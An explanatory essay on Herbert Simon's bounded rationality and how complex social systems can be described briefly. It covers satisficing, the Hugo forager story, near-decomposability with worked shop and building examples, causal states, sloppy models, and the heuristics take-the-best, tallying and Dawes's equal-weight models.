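# Bounded rationality and the compression of complex social systems

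## Bounded rationality and the problem of a complex society

Bounded rationality is choice by an agent with limited information, computing power and time, judged relative to those limits. The term comes from Herbert Simon, an American social scientist who, according to the biographical note *Herbert Simon, 1916--2001*, trained in political science, helped found artificial intelligence, won the Nobel prize in economics and called himself a monomaniac about decision-making. Economists in the 1950s usually modelled people as if they knew all their options and could calculate which was best. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* recounts that Simon proposed replacing this model with one better suited to agents of limited cognitive powers. Researchers in psychology, philosophy and computer science have since taken up the proposal. Bounded rationality also bears on how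 most people manage to live in a society that contains far more than any of them could learn or work out.

A shopkeeper has to order next month's rice. Her sales will depend on the wages of several hundred households, a rival's prices, whether the bus keeps stopping outside her door, harvests and freight rates abroad, and diets and family quarrels she will never hear about. She looks at almost none of this and relies on three numbers instead. She sold 80 bags last month, a coming holiday usually adds 10, and 25 bags remain on the shelf, so she orders 65. If the supplier delivers every week, a bad guess does little harm because she can correct it at the next delivery.

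### What full rational choice demands

Simon began *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955) by listing what a person needs to make a choice under the standard theory. She needs a set of options, the possible outcomes of each option, the probability of each outcome, and a value for every outcome on a scale that ranks all outcomes. For each option *a*, she multiplies the probability P(*s*) that *a* leads to outcome *s* by the value V(*s*) of that outcome, and adds up the products over all of *a*'s possible outcomes. She then picks the option with the largest total.

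The shopkeeper cannot complete even the first step. If she stocks 200 goods and could order any of ten quantities of each, she has 10^200 possible orders to compare. She would then need to foresee every consequence of each order and have a settled view on whether running out of soap before a holiday is worse than throwing away fifty eggs.

Simon objected that nobody had any evidence that people perform, or could perform, such computations when choices are at all complex. His own evidence was also thin. He relied on introspection and what he called casual empiricism, and he conceded that the unconscious might make better decisions than the conscious mind. His stronger argument rests on arithmetic. He estimated that sixteen moves in the middle of a chess game, eight by each player, allow about 10^24 legal sequences. Chess also has fixed rules and hides nothing from either player, advantages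 that a shopkeeper doesn't have in dealing with a town.

### Satisficing

Simon's alternative was satisficing, which means searching until an option meets a set standard, called the aspiration level, and then stopping. In the 1955 version, the chooser sorts outcomes into only two classes, satisfactory and unsatisfactory, and looks for an option whose possible outcomes are all satisfactory. When options come up one after another, she takes the first that passes. Simon tried a procedure of this kind on two middle-game chess positions and found that he could cut the lines of play he examined to fewer than 100 in each. This was a rough trial by one person on two positions, but the gap between 100 and 10^24 leaves plenty of room for error. He also noticed that the saving depended on a feature of chess, which is that enough of the positions that are really won also look won to the player. Otherwise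 the search would have no target.

A two-class scale hides the fact that a person who would accept $15,000 for a house would still rather have $25,000 than $16,000. Simon had two replies to this objection. Offers for a house often arrive one at a time, so the seller must take or refuse $16,000 without knowing whether $25,000 will ever come. And where extra money adds little satisfaction beyond a certain point, two classes approximate the seller's real preferences well enough. Neither reply covers a seller who has both offers at once. Comparing them takes no effort, and a seller who stopped at the first acceptable figure could lose money.

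Satisficing also removes the need for a common scale. Someone comparing two jobs may care about salary, climate, prestige and the pleasantness of the work, but not know how much salary a degree of warmth is worth. She can set a minimum for each and accept a job that meets them all.

A person's aspiration level, the standard an option must meet to be satisfactory, changes with experience. It rises when she finds satisfactory options easily and falls when she has difficulty finding them. Simon offered this only as "a vague principle", but it matters to the theory because lowering the standard eventually makes some option acceptable, while raising it reduces the number of acceptable options. A person who fails to find a satisfactory option can also search more widely. The more persistent she is, in Simon's sense, the more she widens the search before lowering her standard.

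### Neither irrationality nor optimisation with a search cost

None of this makes the satisficer irrational. *What Simon Says* (Heukelom, 2007) explains that, for Simon, behaviour is rational or irrational only in relation to the environment, the agent's capacity to compute, and the agent's goals. Heukelom's example of irrationality is a traveller from Los Angeles to New York who cares only about speed, knows that the plane is faster, and takes the car. A shopkeeper who runs out of umbrellas in a storm that no one forecast has not acted irrationally in this sense. On Heukelom's reading, this definition leaves very little human behaviour irrational, so the useful test is whether some other rule, no harder to follow, would have served the same person better.

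A different misreading turns bounded rationality back into the theory that Simon was attacking. On this view, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces to economists such as George Stigler in 1961, people do maximise, once the theorist adds the cost of searching and thinking to the sum. They search until another hour of it would cost more than it is likely to gain. (Later models of costly attention develop the same thought.)

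Simon had worked through a case of this kind in the appendix to his 1955 paper, in which a house-seller sets an acceptance price each day and sells if an offer beats it. The best acceptance price for any day equals the amount he can expect to get if he does not sell that day and chooses well afterwards, so he can work backwards from the last day. Suppose, for illustration, that each day brings one offer, equally likely to be $14,000, $16,000 or $18,000, and that he must sell by the third day. On the third day he takes whatever he is offered, which is $16,000 on average, so on the second day he should refuse anything less. On the first day, waiting is worth about $16,667, the average of $18,000, $16,000 and the $16,000 he can expect if he refuses an offer of $14,000 on the second day. He should therefore refuse any first-day offer below $16,667.

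The calculation is easy, but it requires the probability of every offer on every later day, which the seller does not know. Simon thought a real seller would start with a high price and adjust it in response to offers until somebody met it, without computing any probabilities.

The seller cannot solve the problem by buying the missing information either, because he does not know how much to spend on it. That depends on how much the information would improve the sale, which he cannot know without further inquiry, and that also costs money. Deciding how long to deliberate is itself a decision, and optimising it requires yet another. The statistician Leonard Savage described a related difficulty in the 1960s, in a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes. Under the strict theory, a person who must bet on a remote digit of pi ought to compute the digit, even if the computation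 costs more than the prize. Savage suspected that amending the theory to allow for the cost of thinking would lead to paradox, but said that he could not prove it.

Despite the regress, an economist can still use a model of optimal search to describe behaviour from outside, claiming only that people act as if they had solved the problem. The model fails as an account of how a person decides, because at some level she has to stop by a rule that she has not optimised. Satisficing supplies such a rule but does not explain where the first standard comes from. The 1955 paper offers little on this beyond the advice to start "quite high".

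### A forager in a maze

The argument so far concerns the decision-maker. Simon turned to the environment in a sequel, "Rational Choice and the Structure of the Environment", published in *Psychological Review* in 1956. It describes a simple creature that has to find food before it starves. Its chance of survival depends on how dense the food is, how many paths branch from each point, how far it can see, and how much energy it can store between meals.

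Simon later turned the model into his only short story, "The Apple", which Club Troppo's *a short story by herbert simon* (2020) reproduces. A man named Hugo lives alone in a castle of innumerable windowless rooms. Each room has four or five glass exit doors, which lock behind him. He can see five or six rooms ahead through the glass. A few rooms contain a table with a meal. When Hugo is hungry, he looks through each door in turn and walks to a table if he sees one. Otherwise, he goes through any door and looks again. Crossing a room takes him almost ten minutes. He usually spots a table within an hour or two, and he has searched for as long as four hours only once.

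Simon remarks that Hugo could have estimated the share of rooms with food if he had known more mathematics. The estimate is short. Let *p* be the share of rooms with a table, *d* the number of doors, *v* the number of rooms he can see ahead, and *H* the number of rooms he can cross before he starves. Each time he moves on, about *d*^*v* new rooms come into view at the far edge of his sight. If tables lie at random and the paths never rejoin, the chance that none of those rooms has a table is (1 − *p*)^(*d*^*v*). He must keep back *v* moves to reach a table once he sees it, which leaves him *H* − *v* useful looks. His chance of starving is therefore

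(1 − *p*)^((*H* − *v*) × *d*^*v*)

With four doors per room and a view five rooms deep, Hugo sees 4^5 = 1,024 new rooms at each step. The story doesn't say how common food is or how long he can go without it, so suppose that one room in 5,000 has a table and that he can cross 50 rooms between meals. His chance of spotting a table is then about 18 per cent at each step and about 91 per cent within twelve rooms, or two hours, which fits the story. His chance of starving on any one search is about 1 in 10,000. Changing one quantity at a time shows which ones his survival depends on.

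| Hugo's castle | Chance of starving |
|---|---|
| As described | 0.01% |
| Half as many tables | 1% |
| Half the endurance (25 rooms) | 1.7% |
| Sight of four rooms, not five | 9.5% |
| Sight of three rooms | 55% |
| Two doors per room, not four | 75% |

Sight and branching matter most because their effects multiply. Seeing one room further quadruples what Hugo can inspect, and losing one room of sight hurts him far more than halving the food. Random scatter is a strong assumption, and if the tables all stood in one distant wing, the formula would greatly overstate his chances. *Simon's satisficing forager model on a lattice*, a loose computer version of the 1956 model, also points to the importance of vision where resources are rare, and adds that a searcher does better by moving fairly directly. Hugo already has that second advantage because the doors lock behind him and he cannot turn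 back.

Hugo has no map, no probabilities and no ranking of outcomes. He has one need, his eyesight and a simple rule, and in that castle they are enough. Simon later compared rational behaviour to a pair of scissors whose blades are the structure of the task environment and the actor's computational capabilities. To someone who studies only Hugo's mind, his rule looks too crude to keep anyone alive. *Models of Environment* (Miłkowski, 2016) ranks the structure of the environment among the most important factors in Simon's account. The castle shows why, since Hugo would usually die if he followed the same rule in a castle where each room had two doors.

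Hugo's troubles begin when he acquires tastes and starts to pass by tables that lack French bread or ripe olives. Once, he rejects four meals, walks for three more hours, and is then so hungry that he eats a fifth that is no better. For several days afterwards he is less particular. His aspiration level rises when times are easy and drops when he is hungry.

### State, compression and regularity

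Hugo also looks for clues because of his tastes. He comes to believe that rooms decorated in green tend to lead to white bread and that blue means olives ahead, and he keeps records to test both ideas. According to Club Troppo's text, these studies succeed only "to a certain extent", but they save him time for a while.

The state of a system is the full list of values that describes it at one moment. For the castle, this would include the contents of every room, the design of every mural and the position of every door, which is more than anyone could write down. A regularity is a stable relation between things one can observe and an outcome one cares about, such as the relation between blue walls and olives. Hugo uses this regularity to replace the state with a much shorter description, the colours he can see through the glass. This replacement is a compression if the short description keeps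 what he needs to answer his question. A system is low-dimensional for a given purpose if a few numbers are enough for that purpose, even though the full state has very many. Researchers on fast and frugal heuristics later studied how well people can predict from a few clues like these colours.

A summary is good only for a given purpose. Hugo's colours may help him find olives, but they are useless for working out whether the rooms run in a circle. Similarly, the shopkeeper's figure of 80 bags of rice leaves out who bought them. That usually does no harm when she plans next month's order, since one customer's extra bag tends to offset another's missing one. But if a single hotel bought 40 of the 80 and is about to close, the total will mislead her, and she needs a second number. To judge whether 80 is a good summary, she has to know what she will use it for and something about how her customers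 are connected, such as whether they buy more or less independently or whether many of them depend on the same employer. Simon used the term "near-decomposability" for one arrangement that makes short descriptions possible, in which parts interact strongly inside groups and only weakly between them.

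## Why a complex system can have a short description

Simon's *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962) illustrates near-decomposability with an imaginary building. Its outside walls let no heat through. The walls between rooms insulate well, though not perfectly, and thin partitions that barely insulate divide each room into cubicles. At first, the temperature varies widely from cubicle to cubicle. A few hours later, all the cubicles in any one room have almost the same temperature, but one room may still be much warmer than another. After several days, the temperature is nearly the same throughout the building.

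Simon gives the example of eight cubicles in three rooms, where heat passes between neighbouring cubicles in the same room 50 to 100 times as readily as it passes through a room wall. For the first few hours, an observer needs a temperature reading from every cubicle. Once the temperature has evened out within each room, three readings are enough, and after several days one reading is enough for all three rooms.

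The same idea applies to anything with interacting parts. Suppose a table lists the parts down the side and again across the top, and each cell shows how strongly one part affects the other. The system is nearly decomposable if some ordering of the parts puts all the large numbers into square blocks along the diagonal, with only small numbers or zeros elsewhere. Each block is a group. Simon concluded that each group behaves almost independently of the others in the short run, and that in the long run the others affect it almost entirely through their aggregates, such as a room's average temperature, rather than through the detail inside them.

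### Four shops in two towns

Ando and Simon (1961), in *Aggregation of Variables in Dynamic Systems*, had already expressed this idea mathematically in what later writers call the Simon–Ando theorem. They showed that one can treat a nearly decomposable system as a combination of two simpler systems, a set of independent groups and an aggregate system with one variable for each group.

A small example shows how this works. Two towns, A and B, have two shops each, and 1,000 customers divide themselves among the four. Every month each shop keeps 69 per cent of its customers, loses 29 per cent to the other shop in its town, and loses 1 per cent to each of the two shops in the other town. Write *a*₁ and *a*₂ for the customers of the two shops in town A, and *b*₁ and *b*₂ for those in town B. Next month's figures for town A are

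next *a*₁ = 0.69*a*₁ + 0.29*a*₂ + 0.01*b*₁ + 0.01*b*₂

next *a*₂ = 0.29*a*₁ + 0.69*a*₂ + 0.01*b*₁ + 0.01*b*₂

Subtracting the second line from the first cancels the terms for town B, so the gap between the two shops next month is 0.40 times the gap this month. Adding the lines gives town A's total next month as 0.98 times its current total plus 0.02 times town B's. The same holds for town B with the letters swapped, so the gap between the two towns next month is 0.96 times the gap this month. After five months, about 1 per cent of the gap between neighbouring shops remains (0.40^5), compared with 82 per cent of the gap between the towns (0.96^5).

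Here is one starting position followed through, with figures rounded to whole customers.

| Month | Shop A1 | Shop A2 | Shop B1 | Shop B2 | Town A | Town B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 600 | 200 | 150 | 50 | 800 | 200 |
| 1 | 474 | 314 | 126 | 86 | 788 | 212 |
| 5 | 374 | 370 | 128 | 127 | 745 | 255 |
| 20 | 316 | 316 | 184 | 184 | 633 | 367 |
| 50 | 269 | 269 | 231 | 231 | 539 | 461 |

From the fifth month on, anyone who knows the two town totals can work out all four shop figures to within about two customers by halving each total.

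Ignoring the weak link between the towns is a good approximation in the short run, but it becomes a bad one over time even though the link doesn't change. Suppose an analyst in town A ignores town B and assumes that the 2 per cent who leave town stay instead, split evenly between the two shops. She forecasts that shop A1 will have 480 customers after one month, and the true figure is 474. After five months she forecasts 402 against a true 374, and after fifty months 400 against 269.

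This example is simpler than most, because every shop sends the same share of its customers to the other town. If shop A1 instead lost 4 per cent of its customers to town B each month and shop A2 lost none, the outflow would depend on how customers were split between the two shops. With 600 customers at A1 and 200 at A2, 24 people would leave. If the same 800 people were split evenly, only 16 would leave. The town total can therefore predict the outflow only once the split has settled. More generally, an aggregate becomes reliable only once the parts of each group have had time to reach their usual proportions.

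The accuracy of the approximation depends on more than the weakness of the links between groups. Courtois (1975), in *Error Analysis in Nearly-Completely Decomposable Stochastic Systems*, related it to the coupling between groups and also to properties of the groups themselves, including how far each one resists being split further. In the example, suppose neighbouring shops exchange 3 per cent of their customers a month rather than 29, while the traffic between towns stays the same. The links within each town are now much weaker, and the gap between neighbours is multiplied by only 0.92 each month. When that gap has fallen to 1 per cent of its original size, only about a tenth of the gap between the towns is left, so by the time the two totals are sufficient, there is little left to forecast.

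### The watchmakers

Simon conceded that vanishingly few conceivable systems are nearly decomposable, so he needed a reason to expect the property in real ones. He offered a parable about two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, who both make watches of about 1,000 parts and are often interrupted by customers' phone calls. Whenever Tempus puts down an unfinished watch to answer the phone, it falls apart and he has to start again. Hora builds stable units of ten parts, joins ten of those into a larger unit, and joins ten of the larger units into a watch, so when he is interrupted he loses only the unit he is working on.

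Suppose the phone rings once for every hundred parts that a watchmaker adds. Tempus then finishes a watch on only about 44 of every million attempts (0.99^1000), while Hora finishes a unit nine times out of ten (0.99^10). Simon estimated that Tempus would take about 4,000 times as long per watch, but the ratio is nearer 2,000. If *p* is the chance of an interruption at each part, a watchmaker must add ((1 − *p*)^(−*n*) − 1)/*p* parts on average to complete a unit of *n* parts. Tempus must therefore add about 2.3 million parts per watch. Hora has 111 units to complete at 10.6 parts each, or about 1,170 parts in all. The corrected ratio is still easily large enough to support Simon's argument, and he warned against taking his figure seriously as a guide to biological evolution.

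Herbert Simon concluded that hierarchies are the complex forms that have had time to evolve. By a hierarchy he meant any system built of parts that are themselves built of parts, whether or not anyone is in charge. He thought the argument might apply to empires too. When Alexander the Great died, his empire broke up into some of the major units from which he and his father had assembled it.

The parable gives a reason to expect stable parts, but not weak links between them. Stable parts can still interact strongly once joined, as the wheels of a working watch do. Simon expected weak links between groups for a separate reason, which is that the capacity for strong bonds is limited. The hydrogen and oxygen atoms in a water molecule use up theirs on each other, so the molecule attracts its neighbours only weakly. Similarly, people can hold only one conversation at a time and don't have time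 for close friendships with a great many others, so a society tends to have dense clusters with thinner connections between them.

A system that divides into parts is also easier to act on. Simon's example was a safe with ten dials of 100 settings each. A burglar trying combinations at random would need about 50 billion billion attempts on average. If the lock were faulty and clicked whenever a dial reached its correct setting, he could work on one dial at a time and would need about 500 attempts on average.

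Most practical problems give no clear sign of where they can be divided. Egidi and Marengo point out in *Cognition, Institutions, Near Decomposability* that people who cannot solve a large problem whole have to guess, and that they almost inevitably separate some parts that affect each other. The resulting mistakes are systematic. For instance, a firm might tell its purchasing department to find the cheapest parts and its repair department to keep repair costs down. Each could do its job well while cheap parts drove up the total bill, and neither would see the reason in its own accounts.

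### When different pasts have the same future

To use near-decomposability, a forecaster has to know something about how the parts of a system interact, but often has only a record of what has happened so far. Cosma Shalizi and James Crutchfield developed an approach called computational mechanics that starts from such records. They treat two pasts as equivalent if they give the same probabilities for everything that could happen next, and they merge all equivalent pasts into one "causal state".

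Suppose a supplier always comes the day after a miss, and comes with probability one half the day after a delivery. Ten days can produce 144 different delivery records, but a shopkeeper forecasting the next day needs to know only whether the supplier came on the most recent day. The 144 records therefore fall into two causal states, those that end with a missed day and those that end with a delivery.

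A causal state can also depend on more than the latest observation. Suppose a shop assistant always works in stints of two days. After each stint, and after each day off, he tosses a coin to decide whether to start a new stint or take the next day off. A colleague who knows only that he worked the last three days cannot tell whether he is halfway through a stint. To find out, she has to count the days he has worked since his last day off. If the count is odd, he is halfway through and will certainly work tomorrow. If it is even, the chance is one half. No fixed number of recent days is always enough for this forecast, but once she knows whether the count is odd or even, the rest of the record does not improve it.

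No smaller summary could predict as well, because merging two causal states would combine pasts that have different futures. The name "causal state" is slightly misleading, because the states group pasts by what they predict, and a good predictor need not be a cause. For example, a falling barometer can help identify the current state and so forecast a storm, but it doesn't cause the storm.

The list of causal states may also be long. Some processes have infinitely many, and in chaotic systems ever finer differences between pasts can matter. The examples above assumed that the forecaster knows the rules. If she has only a limited record, she has to estimate the probabilities, and she may merge two pasts that belong apart or separate two that belong together.

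### Parameters that hardly matter

A model can also be simpler than it looks because most of its parameters, the fixed numbers that a modeller must choose or estimate, have little effect on its predictions. Mark Transtrum, Benjamin Machta, James Sethna and colleagues found that the predictions of models with many parameters often depend strongly on a few combinations of parameters and hardly at all on the rest. They call such models "sloppy".

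Suppose 1,000 people join a gym, half of them under thirty and half over. The manager's model has two parameters, the share of each age group that stays on from one month to the next. Raising both shares changes her forecast of total membership a lot, but raising one and lowering the other by the same amount changes it very little, at least for a while.

| Share staying each month (under thirty / over thirty) | Members after 1 month | After 2 months | After 3 months | After 12 months |
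|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% / 70% | 700 | 490 | 343 | 14 |
| 80% / 60% | 700 | 500 | 364 | 35 |
| 80% / 80% | 800 | 640 | 512 | 69 |

For the first few months, the average of the two shares gives the manager almost everything she needs, so she cannot learn much about the two groups from early membership totals. The first two rows are identical after one month, even though the two age groups are equally loyal in only one of them. If she then advertises only to people over thirty, her forecasts could fail despite their success so far. The average is also less reliable over longer periods. By the end of a year, the 80/60 gym has more than twice as many members as the 70/70 gym, because the people who remain are nearly all from the more loyal group.

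In other cases, the details matter less as time passes. The same researchers studied particles that hop at random along a line. Predicting the pattern after a single hop requires the chance of every possible hop length, but after many hops the pattern depends on little more than the average drift and the rate of spreading. Suppose one walker moves one pace left or right at each step, while another usually stands still but one time in four jumps two paces, also in a random direction. After one step, their possible positions are very different. After 100 steps, both have a typical distance from the start (a standard deviation) of ten paces, and it would be hard to tell a crowd of one kind from a crowd of the other by their final positions alone. Machta and his co-authors called this loss of detail parameter-space compression.

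This short description relies on the individual events being fairly independent, as does the shopkeeper's monthly total of rice sales. If the walkers started copying one another, who copied whom could matter again.

### What a modeller can leave out

In *Prediction and Prescription in Systems Modeling* (1990), Simon noted that the world is orders of magnitude more complex than the largest model a computer can run, so modellers should decide what a model is for before building it. Faster computers can run larger models, but the limit remains. The first of his four ways to save computing power is to ask how much detail over time the question needs and the available data and theories can support. A council deciding whether to build a school needs a forecast of the number of children in each of the next ten years. A daily forecast would take far more computing and rely on guesses.

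His second suggestion was to ask whether the steady state, where a system eventually settles, matters more than the path it takes. If it does, this can save a lot of work. In the example of the two towns, every shop ends up with 250 customers whatever the starting numbers, and one can find that out without calculating the months in between. But this shortcut doesn't help a shopkeeper who will go bankrupt in month three, before the system settles.

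The third way uses near-decomposability directly, by grouping parts and modelling the groups. An economist who forecasts total saving from average wealth alone is making a risky simplification of this kind. Finally, Simon recommended symbolic rather than numerical modelling where it suits the problem. A town planner who knows that the only bridge to the hospital floods every spring can conclude, without simulating any traffic, that the hospital needs a second route.

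Purpose comes first because a model that predicts badly can still lead to a good decision. If two flood defences cost the same and one protects the town at every plausible water level, the council can choose it without knowing how high the river will rise.

### Links that run across the groups

Whether this applies to societies depends on whether they divide into groups with weak links between them. Simon thought they generally do. He pointed to departments in organisations, where each person communicates mostly with a few superiors, subordinates and associates. He also argued that the price of a good depends mainly on the prices and quantities of a few other goods and on a few aggregates, such as the general price level. He gave no figures for either claim, and he made an exception for household consumption, which has strong links to most of the economy.

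The term "strong link" is also ambiguous. Egidi and Marengo distinguish three meanings: one part may have a larger effect on another, a faster effect, or an effect on more of the other parts. These go together in Simon's building, but a society can have links that are strong in one sense and weak in another. For example, a landlord who raises the rent once a year has a slow but large effect on his tenants. An analyst who groups people by how often they interact would probably leave him out of the tenants' group.

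Distance alone is not a major problem. Simon had already noticed that telephone wires let particular people interact strongly even when they live far apart, and he proposed grouping people by who interacts with whom. By that definition, two sisters who talk every day belong to the same group even if they live on different continents.

Overlapping groups are harder to deal with. If twelve people work in three firms of four and belong to four families of three, with one member of each family in each firm, grouping them by either firm or family cuts every tie of the other kind. If both kinds of tie are strong, no way of ordering the table will gather all the large numbers into small blocks.

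Contagion causes a different difficulty because whatever crosses a weak link can grow on the other side. Suppose the cases of a disease double every four days. One infected traveller who starts an outbreak in a second town will have led to about 1,000 cases after forty days. Two travellers would have led to that many only four days sooner, so halving the number of infected travellers delays the outbreak by about four days. In the shop example, halving the traffic between towns would halve its effect in the first month, from 12 customers to 6. With an infection, the strength of the link mostly determines when the outbreak comes and has much less effect on its size. The same is true of rumours and bank runs wherever each new case produces more than one further case.

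Earl and Potts (2004), in *Bounded Rationality and Decomposability*, discuss economic cases including oil, whose price rose sharply in 1979. Oil is close to what the economist Piero Sraffa called a basic commodity, one that goes directly or indirectly into the production of everything else. A jump in its price therefore affects almost every industry, whereas a jump in the price of sheet music by avant-garde composers would affect very few people. Earl and Potts's essay describes how their ideas developed and presents no measurements, but the contrast is hard to dispute.

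A variable that affects every part of a system does not necessarily make the system's description longer. If one price moves costs in every industry, that price is very useful to watch. Oil breaks the assumption that industries are separate, but a modeller can often account for this by adding one variable. She has to know which variable to add, though, and during a decade of stable oil prices she would have little reason to include oil.

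Financial crises are worse in this respect, because the strength of the links can change. Earl and Potts draw on the economist Hyman Minsky, who traced financial instability partly to balance sheets that connect one firm to another. They also observe that only some crashes spread as widely as the 1929 crash, while smaller ones mostly hurt particular parts of the economy. Buffers are one likely reason. Suppose bank A has borrowed from bank B, which has borrowed from bank C, and each has a cushion of $5 million to absorb losses. If A loses $4 million, B loses nothing, but if A loses $12 million, $7 million of the loss falls on B, whose own cushion absorbs $5 million and leaves $2 million to fall on C. An analyst who studied ten years of losses below $5 million would have measured the coupling between these banks as zero.

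### Whether people notice only what decomposes

Simon worried that the world may look decomposable because people fail to see the parts of it that aren't. He wrote that any important systems that are complex without being hierarchic may largely escape our observation and understanding, because analysing them would take more memory and computation than we have. He declined to settle whether the world looks hierarchic because of this limit or because it really is hierarchic. The watchmaker argument persuaded him that the world's real structure was at least half the truth, though perhaps not all of it.

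The worry is serious for anyone who argues from a list of examples, as Simon did with molecules, families and firms. Scientists drew up that list, and they tend to study things they can make progress on. A fairer test would start from a complete record of interactions, such as every payment between firms in a country, and measure how much of the total falls within the best available groups. The analyst would also have to run the same search on randomly shuffled data, since anyone who looks hard enough for groups will find some by chance.

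However, while selective attention could explain why people study rooms and departments rather than something more tangled, it could not explain why forecasts about the rooms come true. People also sometimes notice tangled systems. Everybody noticed the oil shock, and people queue outside failing banks, but they usually lack a short description of the danger beforehand.

People also create some of the separation they later observe. Earl and Potts suggest that institutions help people with limited minds cope by dividing the world into separable units. A household that sets aside fixed sums for rent, food and holidays can decide about each without reconsidering the others. A company can keep its products from sharing a technology or brand name so that the failure of one does less damage to the rest, though it loses the savings from sharing. In such cases the short description is accurate partly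 because people keep the parts separate, and it can become inaccurate if they stop.

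## Predicting from a few cues

A short description of a complex system helps only someone who can find it. A forecaster usually has some clues and a limited number of past cases, and has to decide which clues to use and how to combine them. Psychologists call each clue a cue, meaning an observable feature used to predict an outcome. The blue walls in Hugo's castle were a cue for olives. A heuristic is a rule that predicts or decides while ignoring some of the available information. Two of the simplest are take-the-best and tallying.

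### Hamburg or Cologne

In *Reasoning the Fast and Frugal Way*, Gigerenzer and Goldstein (1996) asked how well simple rules predict which of two German cities has more inhabitants. They took the 83 cities with more than 100,000 people and recorded nine yes-or-no cues for each, such as whether the city had a football team in the top division. The city with a team was larger in 87 per cent of the pairs where only one city had one, and this percentage is the cue's validity.

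A person who uses take-the-best goes through these steps:

1. If she has heard of only one of the two cities, she chooses that one. If she has heard of neither, she guesses.
2. If she has heard of both, she looks up the cue with the highest validity.
3. If she knows that one city has the feature and doesn't know this of the other, she chooses the first city and stops.
4. Otherwise she moves to the next most valid cue and repeats step 3. If she runs out of cues, she guesses.

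With tallying, she counts the cues in favour of each city and chooses the city with more, guessing if there is a tie. Here are both rules applied to Hamburg and Cologne, for a person who knows all nine cues.

| Cue | Validity | Hamburg | Cologne |
|---|---|---|---|
| National capital | 100% | no | no |
| Former exposition site | 91% | yes | yes |
| Top-division football team | 87% | yes | yes |
| On the Intercity train line | 78% | yes | yes |
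| State capital | 77% | yes | no |
| One-letter licence plate | 75% | no | yes |
| University | 71% | yes | yes |
| In the industrial belt | 56% | no | no |
| Formerly in East Germany | 51% | no | no |
| **Cues in favour** | | 5 | 5 |

The first four cues don't distinguish Hamburg from Cologne, but the fifth favours Hamburg, so a person using take-the-best chooses Hamburg without looking at the last four. Tallying gives each city five points, so a person using it has to guess. Hamburg is the right answer, with about 1.65 million people in these data to Cologne's 950,000. Both rules can also get the same pair wrong. They favour Stuttgart over Essen, mainly because Stuttgart has a football team and is a state capital, but Essen had about 47,000 more people.

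The first step of take-the-best makes use of ignorance. Gigerenzer and Goldstein surveyed 26 students in Chicago and found that the German cities they had heard of were larger than the ones they hadn't in about 80 per cent of comparisons. Suppose a student has heard of half the cities and knows nothing else about them. In about half of all pairs she recognises exactly one city, and choosing it is right 80 per cent of the time. She guesses on the rest, so she scores about 65 per cent overall. If she then learned the names of the remaining cities and nothing more, she would have to guess every time, and her score would fall to 50 per cent.

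Gigerenzer and Goldstein then simulated people who knew different amounts about the cities. They compared the two rules with multiple regression, a standard statistical method that weights the cues so that their total fits the known cases as closely as possible. On average, take-the-best was right in 65.8 per cent of pairs, regression in 65.7 per cent and tallying in 65.6 per cent. Take-the-best used about six of a possible twenty pieces of information per pair.

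These scores are practically identical, but the contest did not yet test prediction, because the researchers gave take-the-best the true order of the cues and gave regression the cities' actual populations. A real forecaster would have to learn both from experience.

### Adding without weighing

In the 1970s, the American psychologist Robyn Dawes argued that forecasters can often do without carefully weighting the cues they use. *The surprising power of simple predictions* (Harford, 2026) links his interest in the subject to a man in a secure psychiatric ward who believed that he was growing breasts. The psychiatrists suspected a delusion brought on by a parent's recent death. After six weeks, somebody asked the man to take off his shirt, and it turned out that he had a genetic condition and was growing breasts.

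Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, called a linear model "proper" if its weights are chosen to best fit the outcome, and "improper" if they are chosen any other way. The simplest improper model gives every cue the same weight. Its user picks the cues, decides whether each one raises or lowers the prediction, puts them on a common scale, and adds them up.

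The cues must be on a common scale before they are added. In one of Dawes's examples, two people apply to graduate school, the first with a test score of 750 and a grade average of 3.3, the second with 680 and 3.7. Adding the raw numbers would make the grades almost irrelevant. If applicants average 700 on the test with a standard deviation of 50, and 3.5 on grades with a standard deviation of 0.2, the first applicant is one standard deviation above average on the test and one below on grades, for a total of 0. The second is 0.4 below on the test and one above on grades, for a total of 0.6, and so ranks higher.

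Dawes collected studies that compared such models with human judges. The figures below are correlations between forecast and outcome, where 1 is a perfect linear relation and 0 is none. The random weights had the right sign but were otherwise arbitrary.

| Outcome | Human judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Regression on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis, 861 patients | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
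| First-year grades, 90 students | 0.33–0.37 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later faculty ratings, 111 students | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

Even random weights beat the average judge, though only slightly in the first study. The judges' figure in the last row comes from only 23 of the students. Regression clearly beat equal weights only for the psychiatric patients. This fits Dawes's rule of thumb that a forecaster needs 15 or 20 cases per cue before regression weights do better than equal ones. The psychiatric study had 861 patients for 11 test scores, or 78 per score, while the study of grades had only nine students per cue.

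Weights matter so little because different weighted sums of the same cues tend to rise and fall together. If two cues are uncorrelated, a total that counts the first double has a correlation of 0.80 with a total that counts the second double. If the cues have a correlation of 0.5, the correlation between the totals rises to 0.93.

People still have to choose the cues and know whether each one raises or lowers the prediction. Dawes describes a study in which doctors coded features of biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease and rated the overall severity of each case. Their ratings had almost no relation to how long the patients lived, but a regression on the features they had coded did predict survival. The doctors knew which features to look for but combined them poorly. Adding up cues also works only if an increase in each cue generally changes the prediction in the same direction,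 whatever the values of the other cues. A town planner could not simply add rainfall to the other cues if rain helps farms on sandy soil and ruins farms on clay.

A crude total can be useful in private life too. In one study that Dawes reports, 42 people recorded how often they and their partners had sex and how often they argued. All 12 unhappy couples argued more often than they had sex, compared with only two of the 30 happy couples.

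### Twenty data sets

Dawes's comparison gave equal weights a slight advantage. Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009) point out in *Homo Heuristicus* that the early studies tested regression on new cases but didn't test equal weights the same way. Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein corrected this in 1999. They took 20 data sets from psychology, biology, sociology and economics and turned each into paired questions, such as which of two Chicago high schools had the higher dropout rate. They fitted each rule to part of the data and tested it on the rest. Todd and Gigerenzer give the averages, including those for a "minimalist" version of take-the-best that looks up cues in random order.

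| Rule | Cues used | Correct on fitted data | Correct on new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimalist | 2.2 | 69% | 65% |
| Take-the-best | 2.4 | 75% | 71% |
| Tallying | 7.7 | 73% | 69% |
| Multiple regression | 7.7 | 77% | 68% |

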